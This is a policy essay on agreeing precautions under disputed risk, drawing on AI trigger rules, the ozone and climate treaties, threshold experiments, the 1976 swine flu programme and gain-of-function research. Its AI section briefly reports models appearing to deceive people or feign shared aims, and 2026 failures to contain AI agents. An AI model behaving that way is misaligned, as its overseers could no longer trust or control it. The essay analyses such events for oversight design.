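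They start from the possibility that AI will transform society within about ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that nobody knows what the benefits and dangers will be, that such a technology will need some form of government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. A government that waits for clear evidence will therefore lack the staff and legal powers to act on it. Many sceptics could accept this argument because it doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely, though those who think transformative AI is a century or more away have less reason to hurry.

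The running example shows how the parties might share the cost. If the new institutions did nothing except make the trigger rule possible, the sceptical party would pay at most 0.03 units for them and the concerned party up to 87.8. Winter and Bullock's measures have other uses, such as preventing cyberattacks, which should make the sceptical party willing to pay more. It may still worry that a government with new powers will use them before any trigger is met. Legislators could reduce that worry by writing the conditions for using the powers into the law that creates them.

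### Evidence that comes too late or settles nothing

The most serious objection to all these rules is that the decisive evidence may arrive too late to act on, or may never persuade both sides. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty based on if-then commitments, and one objection is that the parties would race to the brink and hope they can stop there.

Negotiation could make this problem worse because the parties care about different errors. The sceptical party mainly wants to avoid false alarms. Suppose it proposes a stricter signal that gives a false alarm only 2.5% of the time but appears before only half of catastrophes. The sceptical party's expected gain rises slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04 units, while the concerned party's falls from 87.8 to 48.8. A concerned party with no better alternative would still sign. A trigger that both sides accept may therefore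 miss many catastrophes.

The parties may also disagree about what the signal means. If the sceptical party thinks the signal would appear 10% of the time in a safe world, instead of 5%, its credence rises only to 1.07% and it expects to lose by signing. Decades of temperature measurements help to settle such disputes, but some of McKitrick's critics still rejected every temperature series as too unreliable to base a tax on. AI has no comparable record, and the forecasters in the 2023 debate expected even their best cruxes to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

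*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that some triggers have already been met. Someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might have required a pause once AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, and nobody paused. The argument relies a little too much on hindsight, since mild deception in a test might be common even if AI turns out to be safe, which would make it weak evidence of danger. Still, the example shows how easily people can reinterpret a vague condition once it has been met.

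The incidents of 2026 raise the same difficulty. In the weeks before a LawAI event in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. A concerned party could call these failures the signal to act, while a sceptical party could answer that they happened during tests and led to better precautions. Because no law had defined the signal beforehand, neither can show that the other is changing its position. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold concluded that voluntary reports were not enough and called for mandatory reports and the power to investigate serious incidents.

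A usable AI trigger therefore needs a precise event, a body outside the companies to decide whether it has happened, and a deadline for deciding. The parties also have to settle what happens if that body can't reach a conclusion. In 1976 the US government started a vaccination programme against swine flu without agreeing on what evidence would make it stop. An AI law could put the precaution into effect unless the body finds that the signal is absent, much as Murphy's tax stays high until temperatures fall behind the forecasts. The sceptical party would then have to accept the precaution when the evidence is unclear, and would probably want a concession in return.

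## Climate treaties between governments that disagreed about the danger

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, put the burden of proof on reluctant governments. Its largest cut in ozone-depleting chemicals would take effect automatically unless a large majority of the parties voted to stop it. The 1992 UN climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement also allow for later evidence, but neither contains such an automatic step, and both have achieved much less.

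### A modest ozone treaty that grew stricter

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the hole, and nobody had shown that ozone loss was already harming people. In the preamble, the governments therefore called their measures precautionary and made the eventual elimination of these chemicals their goal, subject to "developments in scientific knowledge".

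The United States proposed an eventual cut of about 95% in CFCs, while the European Community initially wanted little more than a cap on production. Under the original terms of the Montreal Protocol (FCDO, 1990), industrialised countries agreed to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then reduce it to 80% of that level and, from July 1998, to 50%. The final 50% cut was close to the midpoint between the two opening positions.

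Under a negotiating draft from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the 50% cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world consumption, decided otherwise. The signed treaty kept a version of this rule. A government that doubted the danger therefore had to persuade most of the others that the cut was unnecessary, whereas under an ordinary treaty it could have avoided the cut by refusing to sign the next agreement.

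The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to review its measures in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific, technical and economic assessments. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on any chemical already covered, and the new limits bound every party without a new round of ratification.

The evidence soon supported the cautious side. Within weeks of the signing, measurements from research aircraft linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. In 1990 the parties moved the 50% cut forward to 1995 (the text is in the Marine Mammal Commission's treaty compendium), and in 1992 they tightened the limits again.

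| Limit for industrialised countries, as a share of 1986 use | Signed in 1987 | After the 1992 changes |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in early 1994 | 80% | 25% |
| CFCs in 1996 | 80% | 0% |
| CFCs in 1999 | 50% | 0% |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) in 1994 | 100% | 0% |

The compromise on a 50% cut by 1998 lasted less than three years. Some of the first substitutes for CFCs also damaged ozone, though less severely, so the parties later agreed to phase those out too, with a final date of 2030 for industrialised countries. Projections show the ozone layer returning to its 1980 state by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

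### The 1992 convention and scientific certainty

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. Its third article states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" precautions. The same sentence adds that climate policies should be cost-effective.

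A government can accept this sentence without changing its policy. The sceptical party in the running example rejects the precaution because it puts the risk at 0.12%, not because it demands certainty. The sentence rules out waiting for near-certainty, but it doesn't specify what lower probability is enough to justify acting.

Several European governments wanted rich countries to make a binding promise to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States, under President George H. W. Bush, refused, and the cautious governments settled for a non-binding aim. The reluctant governments, in turn, accepted that uncertainty did not excuse delay, and agreed to report their emissions and to keep meeting to review whether the commitments were adequate.

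The convention's weak terms made it easier for governments to join, and eventually all of them did. The United States was the first industrialised country to join, according to an article posted by SEEC, a group of Democrats in Congress. The first review found the commitments inadequate and led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The protocol did set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it.

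In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate convention and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, as WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) reports. The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the UN's formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). Leaving the scientific panel could do more lasting damage to future agreements, because governments can't adjust a treaty to the evidence unless they accept someone's account of that evidence.

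### Self-chosen pledges under the Paris Agreement

In Paris, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country must submit a pledge, but it chooses the pledge itself and faces no penalty for missing it. Governments are supposed to update and strengthen their pledges every five years (Harlan, 2026, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*).

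Self-chosen pledges suit governments that disagree about the danger, because each can promise what it thinks is worthwhile given its own estimate of that danger. They also make the agreement weak. In the running example, the concerned party could pledge the full precaution and the sceptical party nothing, and both would be complying. The pledges may add up to little more than governments would have done anyway. The five-year cycle was meant to solve this by exposing the shortfall so that other governments and voters could press for more.

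The latest round of climate pledges still falls short of the cuts needed. By September 2025, only 64 parties had submitted or announced new pledges, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the previous year's assessment. About two-thirds of all countries had done so by October 2026. If they keep these pledges, emissions will fall by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would take a 45% cut, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

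UNEP now projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put the estimate with pledges at 2.3°C to 2.5°C. UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment from November, projects 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7°C under current policies. It projects 2.1°C if they also keep their long-term promises, but many of those promises lack policies to carry them out.

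The record since 2015 looks better. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* puts projected warming at that time at 3°C to 3.5°C, and projections have fallen since. It is hard to know how much of the fall is due to the Paris Agreement, because solar and wind power also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

*So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, and has left twice, most recently on 27 January 2026. Trump has called global warming a "con job" and the agreement a "rip off". Evidence could in principle settle the first complaint, which is about the danger, but a government could fully accept the science and still make the second, which is about who pays.

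### Laboratory games with a danger threshold

Experiments can separate these two kinds of obstacle. The economist Scott Barrett argued that governments should find it easy to cooperate if they know exactly where a catastrophe begins. Each country's cuts then make the difference between safety and disaster, so "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*.

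*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. The instructions didn't mention the climate. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but lost a much larger sum if the pool fell short of a threshold. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. Then they all contributed at once.

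Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, or both could vary. A spinning wheel picked the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
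|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they did not know the size of the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it, and all four incurred it when the wheel was spun. When the threshold was known, only two groups failed, each because one player contributed far less than they had pledged.

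The players' incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the others contribute 135 chips, a player who adds the last 15 pays €6, gets €0.75 back and avoids a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, so nobody gains by spending €1 on it, although it is worth €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change this calculation, because the average loss is still €15.

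The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold would stop players from cooperating. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment. If the threshold lies in a range of R chips, the chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/R, so it is worth buying only if R is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with 100 students playing each.

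| Possible thresholds | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When the range was 20 chips instead of 10, no group had any chance of escaping it, as the theory predicts.

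Disagreement about the probabilities can't explain these failures, because the experimenters told every player in a group the same ones. A group that pooled its members' estimates perfectly would have faced the same temptation. Parties that come to agree on the probability of catastrophe may therefore still fail to act on it.

A warning that narrows the range of possible thresholds might help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group's total contribution fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it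 was between $108 and $132.

Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90% contributed at least that much. So did 30% of the groups that got no warning, 40% of those that got the vague warning and 70% of those that got the precise one. With only ten groups in each version, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe. This is discouraging for trigger rules, since few real warning signs are that precise.

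The games isolate one cause of failure, which is hard to do with real treaties. Their results also resemble the Paris record, in which pledges fall short of the agreed goal and policies fall short of the pledges. But high costs or short election cycles could produce the same pattern without any uncertainty about thresholds. The players were anonymous, had identical interests and risked only small sums. States differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, deal with one another for decades, and can reward or punish each other. The success rates in the tables therefore do not show how often real treaties succeed. The games are more useful as evidence that a shared fear of catastrophe may not be enough to make a voluntary agreement work.

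### Why ozone was easier than carbon

Governments were also unsure how much CFC the ozone layer could tolerate, so the Montreal Protocol must have succeeded for reasons other than certainty about that limit. One was the low cost of the cuts relative to the damage they could prevent. If a treaty's cuts cost a tenth of that damage, the treaty is worthwhile for any government that thinks the damage is more than 10% likely without it. A government at 20% and another at 90% would both want the treaty. If the cuts cost half as much as the damage, only the second government would.

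CFCs were much cheaper to replace than fossil fuels. They had a limited range of uses, and chemical companies could develop substitutes for most of them. Fossil fuels power most of the world economy and cause over 70% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Climate Action Tracker. The alternatives were expensive when governments signed the climate convention. Solar and wind power have since become far cheaper, which may do more for climate policy than further agreement about the danger.

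A country's threshold for acting alone also rises with the number of countries involved. Suppose ten identical countries share the costs and the damage equally. A country that acts alone pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a tenth of their benefit, so its threshold is ten times the group's. In the cheap case, that raises the threshold from 10% to 100%, so even a government certain of the damage would gain nothing by acting alone. With two countries, the threshold would be only 20%. A small number of companies, mostly in rich countries, made nearly all the world's CFCs, so relatively few governments could solve most of the problem. Every country emits carbon dioxide, although the largest economies emit most of it.

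The ozone treaty also penalized countries for staying out by requiring its parties to stop importing CFCs from them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) covers these rules on trade with non-parties. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to. In their game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a player who expects everyone else to contribute 20 chips gains €8 by holding back the ten expensive ones. A fine of more than €8 would remove that temptation, even if nobody learned anything more about the threshold.

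Poorer countries got ten more years to phase out CFCs, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer countries helped them switch to substitutes. Bargaining theory recommends this kind of concession when one party values an agreement much more than another. China and India joined after the parties had agreed to set up the fund.

Changes in how likely governments thought the danger was also mattered, since the evidence on ozone became much stronger soon after the ozone treaty was signed, and stricter limits followed. But the evidence on climate change has also become much stronger since 1992, and governments' pledges have not kept up. The adjustable terms probably failed for carbon mainly because acting on the evidence was expensive and remained voluntary. Climate Action Tracker lists Canada, New Zealand and the United States as countries that are rolling back climate action, although Canada and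 New Zealand are still in the Paris Agreement.

Advanced AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems. It is more like carbon in that a developer who stops has no cheap substitute to sell, and nobody knows how capable a system must be to be dangerous. Governments could copy the ozone treaty by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that stay outside an AI agreement. In the running example, the sceptical party would join if it would lose more than 9.4 units without those chips, even with its view of the risk unchanged.

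## The 1976 swine flu vaccination decision

In March 1976, the US government decided to vaccinate every American against swine flu. It set no conditions for changing that decision, whereas the ozone treaty obliged governments to review the evidence at least every four years. The feared pandemic never came, the vaccine appeared to cause a rare form of paralysis, and officials stopped the programme in December.

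Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the next month, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to draw lessons from it. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they reconstructed the decision from official files and interviews. They found that the government's advisers had assigned quite different probabilities to a pandemic and had never compared them.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

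In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that he and three others had swine flu. Doctors eventually confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) puts the number infected at about 200.

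The virus had evidently spread from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. It also resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, 500,000 of them in the United States. Many specialists believed that a new type of flu virus always led to a pandemic and that one was due every decade or so, but they based this on only a few pandemics.

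Other evidence was reassuring. By early March, health agencies around the world had found no other human cases that they couldn't trace to pigs. The advisers worried because one of about a dozen known patients had died, but the death rate among everyone infected was between one in 200 and one in 500. One death is too little evidence to estimate the death rate reliably in either group.

### Private probabilities and public words

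CDC's vaccine advisory committee met on 10 March. Most of those present privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, while the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought it very likely. They later told Neustadt and Fineberg these figures, but did not argue about them at the meeting, because they considered them personal judgements rather than science. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible and that nobody could be sure it would be mild.

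They may not have had the same event in mind. Some may have used their figure separately for the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Someone who gave each a 2% chance would put the chance of another 1918 pandemic at one in 2,500.

The probability became harder to recognise as the advice moved up the government.

| Date in 1976 | Source | Description of the danger |
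|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Advisers, in private | mostly 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | Memo by David Sencer, CDC's director | "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | Note from health secretary David Mathews to the budget director | the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Ford's announcement | "a very real possibility" of an epidemic |
| July | Theodore Cooper, the senior federal health official under Mathews, to Ford | possible, with probability "unknown" |

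Sencer, who directed CDC, and Millar, who ran the programme there, say in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that one of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But Sencer's memo listed, as its second fact, the new virus's relationship to the 1918 virus and the number of Americans who died in that pandemic.

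When Mathews asked for the probability, an aide answered, "Unknown." Mathews later explained that he took this to mean the probability was at least above zero, and that this was enough reason to act if there was still time. He thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

One adviser, Reuel Stallones, described the committee's logic as a two-by-two table of pandemic or no pandemic against vaccination programme or no programme. Public health suffered only if there was a pandemic and no programme. On the table's assumption that vaccination has no downside, any probability of a pandemic above zero justifies it, so there is no reason to ask for an estimate. In the running example, the equivalent would be a precaution with a threshold of 0% instead of 2%.

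On 24 March Ford met scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. He asked who favoured going ahead, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, though one expert later regretted keeping quiet. That afternoon he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

The show of hands did not reveal whether a supporter put the probability of a pandemic at 2% or 20%. Neustadt and Fineberg add that one expert may have a mild pandemic in mind and another a deadly but improbable one, and both can support vaccination without discovering that they disagree. They may then respond differently to the same new evidence, as may the experts who agreed on a 2% discount rate for different reasons.

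The lack of probability estimates mattered most in July. Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, and Cooper said no. Most specialists thought the danger was falling with each week without a case, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'". Ford decided to continue the program.

Some of the experts did give probabilities anonymously for an academic study later that year. According to Sencer and Millar, it mainly found that vaccinating only people over 25 would be the most cost-effective policy. The study did not influence the March decision, and the scientists who took part resented having to put numbers on their judgements.

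### Making vaccine and waiting

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, wanted the government to make the vaccine but hold off on using it. At the March meeting he asked when officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. In April he wrote to Sencer that the government should vaccinate people only if swine flu broke out again. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies.

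Only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They usually slaughtered their roosters at that point, and if they did so this time, they could not resume production for months. The decision to start injecting people could have waited until summer, but Sencer's memo combined the two into a single "go or no go" choice with a two-week deadline.

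Sencer and his staff rejected waiting because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, whereas flu makes people ill within days and air travel could spread it across the country. At a meeting in June, CDC officials argued that a vaccination campaign would take two to three months, while a pandemic virus could become widespread in less than two. State officials added that their plans had gone too far to change.

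Officials also feared blame. John Seal, a senior federal scientist, recalled that he or a colleague warned Sencer that if a pandemic came, people would say "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

Sabin, who had supported the programme in March, argued at the June meeting for stockpiling the vaccine and having trained local volunteers ready to vaccinate everyone in an affected area within one or two days. In their paper against stockpiling, CDC staff hadn't considered training volunteers in advance and had assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have vaccinated their populations within two months if the virus had reappeared.

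The campaign vaccinated only about a quarter of adults in eleven weeks. This seems to support CDC's doubts, but it is weak evidence of what an emergency campaign could have done, because people had little reason to hurry when there was no swine flu. Other countries chose intermediate policies. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, and Canada's health ministry recommended shots for about half the population.

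### The insurance dispute, the campaign and the halt

Manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine without liability insurance. In 1974 an appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against a vaccine company after a baby caught polio, even though experts had testified that the vaccine was not the cause. On 25 June 1976 an insurance trade association told officials that insurers would not cover the swine flu manufacturers. Insurers worried less about losing lawsuits than about the cost of defending an unknown number of them. Because they could not predict that cost, they refused to provide cover at any price, whereas Mathews had treated an unknown probability as a reason to act.

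Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when the press reported deaths from a mysterious respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but by then a bill was well advanced, and Ford signed it on 12 August. It required people harmed by the vaccine to bring their claims against the federal government. Because nobody had defined a real warning sign, a false alarm in effect triggered the legislation.

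Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their shots, and nine states suspended vaccination. CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some deaths were bound to follow vaccination by chance. The states soon resumed vaccination, but hardly any children got shots. Trials had shown that children needed two doses, and there was enough suitable vaccine for only about one child in twelve.

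In November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated within the month before they fell ill. Officials had not yet measured the risk, so they could not ask people for informed consent to it. On 16 December, with no swine flu spreading, they suspended the programme.

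By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, or 45 million according to Sencer and Millar. In January 1977 CDC's advisers estimated one extra case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations, which implies 200 to 400 extra cases among 40 million people. The estimated risk of death was one in two million vaccinations, which implies about 20 deaths.

### What Neustadt and Fineberg recommended

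Neustadt and Fineberg thought the experts should have given separate probabilities for the virus spreading and for its being severe. If two people give different numbers, each has to explain why, which reveals assumptions that a general agreement hides. They admitted that doctors would resist. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give Mathews or Ford a number.

Their second-best remedy was to insist on an answer to Alexander's question. Before adopting a plan, experts should say what evidence would make them change it and what they would do instead. People can answer that question without giving a probability, so it is also useful in AI policy, where many sceptics decline to give one.

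They also thought the government should have separated the decision to make vaccine from the decision to use it. Sencer could have kept the rest of his plan but made the start of vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a specified size. If he feared the White House would hesitate, he could have made the trigger automatic.

Congress's auditors had recommended reviewing such programmes at fixed points. Neustadt and Fineberg agreed but thought reviews would achieve little unless officials had first published their assumptions. Officials had assumed that one dose per person would be enough, that there would be enough eggs to make the vaccine, that insurers would be willing to provide cover, and that stockpiling the vaccine would not be useful. Several of these assumptions had failed by July, but nobody had listed them as conditions of the plan for Ford to check.

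### The defence of the decision

Sencer and Millar still thought in 2006 that the government had been right to put protection first, and that it is "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". The programme cost $137 million, very little compared with the cost of a severe pandemic. In 1918 several months had passed between the first outbreak at an army camp and the widespread ones, so the lack of widespread outbreaks in spring 1976 was weak evidence that none would come. They add that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré.

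The absence of a pandemic is weak evidence against the higher estimates. An expert who put the probability of a pandemic at 20% gave an 80% chance of no pandemic, while an expert who put it at 2% gave a 98% chance. The outcome therefore favours the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

Vaccination might have been justified at the advisers' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 60,000 Americans, roughly as many as in 1957. CDC's specialists never expected to vaccinate more than 150 million people, about 70% of the population. If the vaccine prevented 70% of deaths among them, it would have saved about 29,000 lives. At one death per two million people vaccinated, its side effects would have killed 75. Counting only deaths, vaccination was better than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 0.25%, and all the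 advisers' estimates were higher. However, nobody knew the risk of side effects in March, and storing the vaccine might have kept much of the benefit while avoiding the harm if no pandemic came.

I think the defence justifies making the vaccine but not starting to use it in October. By then the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. To fall below 0.25%, someone who started at 2% would need evidence about 8 times as probable if no pandemic was coming as if one was, and someone who started at 20% would need evidence nearly 100 times as probable. They might still have disagreed about whether to go ahead, but they would have known how much weight each had to give the quiet months. Sencer and Millar themselves concede that the decision to begin vaccinating based on Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate".

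### Staged action in later flu plans

Before 1976, American officials mostly planned for a pandemic only after someone had found a new virus, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. In late 1977 CDC and other agencies proposed vaccinating high-risk groups every year, which would give them a working system to expand in an emergency. The federal government's response to H5N1 bird flu in 2024 closely matched Alexander's advice. While the virus was spreading among American dairy cattle, the government arranged to have about 4.8 million doses of vaccine prepared but did not start vaccinating the public.

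Staged plans do not solve every problem the 1976 programme had. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, finds that official messages, media reports and public views of the vaccine still diverged during the 2009 flu pandemic, despite careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons. Health agencies have defined a pandemic by how far a virus spreads, not by how deadly it is. A trigger based on that definition alone would set off the same response to a mild pandemic as to one as deadly as the 1918 pandemic.

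## Rules for risky virus research, where risk estimates were orders of magnitude apart

Both sides of the dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous published their risk estimates, unlike the swine flu advisers of 1976, who never compared their probabilities of a pandemic. The estimates differed by a factor of millions. US officials have set or changed the rules for this research five times since 2014 without settling which estimate is more accurate.

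The dispute began in 2011, when two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They hoped to find warning signs that health agencies could look for in natural strains. Critics feared that a laboratory accident or misuse of the published results could start a pandemic with a virus that had killed over 60% of the people known to have caught it, as *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts.

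### Two estimates from the same accident records

The higher estimate comes from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). It used accident reports from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens at the second-highest level of containment. Those laboratories had four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of starting a pandemic each year, and they rounded the upper figure to 0.1%.

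The last step is to multiply by the number of deaths. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary that puts the deaths from a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion and the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figures are inconsistent, because multiplying 2 million deaths by the lower probability, 0.01%, gives only 200. Both this estimate and the summary's parallel estimate per worker work only if the lower death toll is 20 million, so the 2 million is probably an error.

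Fouchier (2015), the head of one of the two H5N1 laboratories, replied in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*. He used the same records but argued that, given his laboratory's precautions, an accident would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. The table applies the same death tolls, 20 million to 1.4 billion, to both sides' probabilities.

| For one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
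|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of starting a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.000000003% |
| Average time between pandemics | 1,000 to 10,000 years | 33 billion years |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | 0.0006 to 0.04 |

If the laboratory's research saved one life a year, it would be well worth the risk on Fouchier's figures, but the other figures imply at least 2,000 expected deaths for each life saved. Averaging is little help with estimates this far apart, because the result depends heavily on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of Fouchier's probability and the lowest of the others is about 900 times their geometric mean.

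### Where the factor of millions comes from

The accident rate explains very little of the gap. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, which seems to favour Fouchier. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, point out that if nobody has seen an infection in n laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at which the chance of seeing no infections is about 5%. With 2,000 laboratory-years, the limit is 0.15%, just below the 0.2% they had assumed. Only some of those laboratories worked with viruses, so the real limit is higher. They add that people had caught infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan in roughly the same period, and that laboratories everywhere tend to under-report accidents.

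The chance that an infection would spread matters more, but not enough to close the gap between the estimates. Even if it were 0.05%, a hundredth of the lowest figure that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, their lowest risk estimate would still be about 33,000 times Fouchier's.

Most of the gap therefore comes from how much each side thinks safety measures reduce the risk. Fouchier describes a facility where trained staff do all experiments in closed cabinets, work in pairs when handling animals, wear protective equipment and have been vaccinated against H5N1. These measures surely reduce the risk, but to reduce it by a factor of 3 million to 33 million, a laboratory would need about seven barriers that fail independently and each stop nine accidents out of ten. Real barriers often fail together. For example, if a worker doesn't notice an infection, neither isolation nor treatment will begin in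 time.

Fouchier's figure is also too low to allow for a mistake in the reasoning behind it. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that his laboratory is no safer than the lower estimate of 0.01% a year, that possibility alone makes the yearly probability of a pandemic one in ten million, over 3,000 times his figure. His laboratory may well have been much safer than average, but nobody could justify the confidence that a figure of one in 33 billion requires.

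Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has the opposite weakness, because it applies an average rate from many laboratories, working on many pathogens, to a few laboratories that took unusual precautions. Their upper figure also combines a 60% chance of escape with the death toll expected if the altered virus stayed extremely lethal. Their lower figure is easier to defend and already high enough to rule out research with modest benefits.

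### What the commissioned study could settle

Critics of the research had asked for an impartial, quantitative study of its risks and benefits, and predicted that it would show the influenza experiments to be unjustifiable. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the study, and Gryphon reported in 2016.

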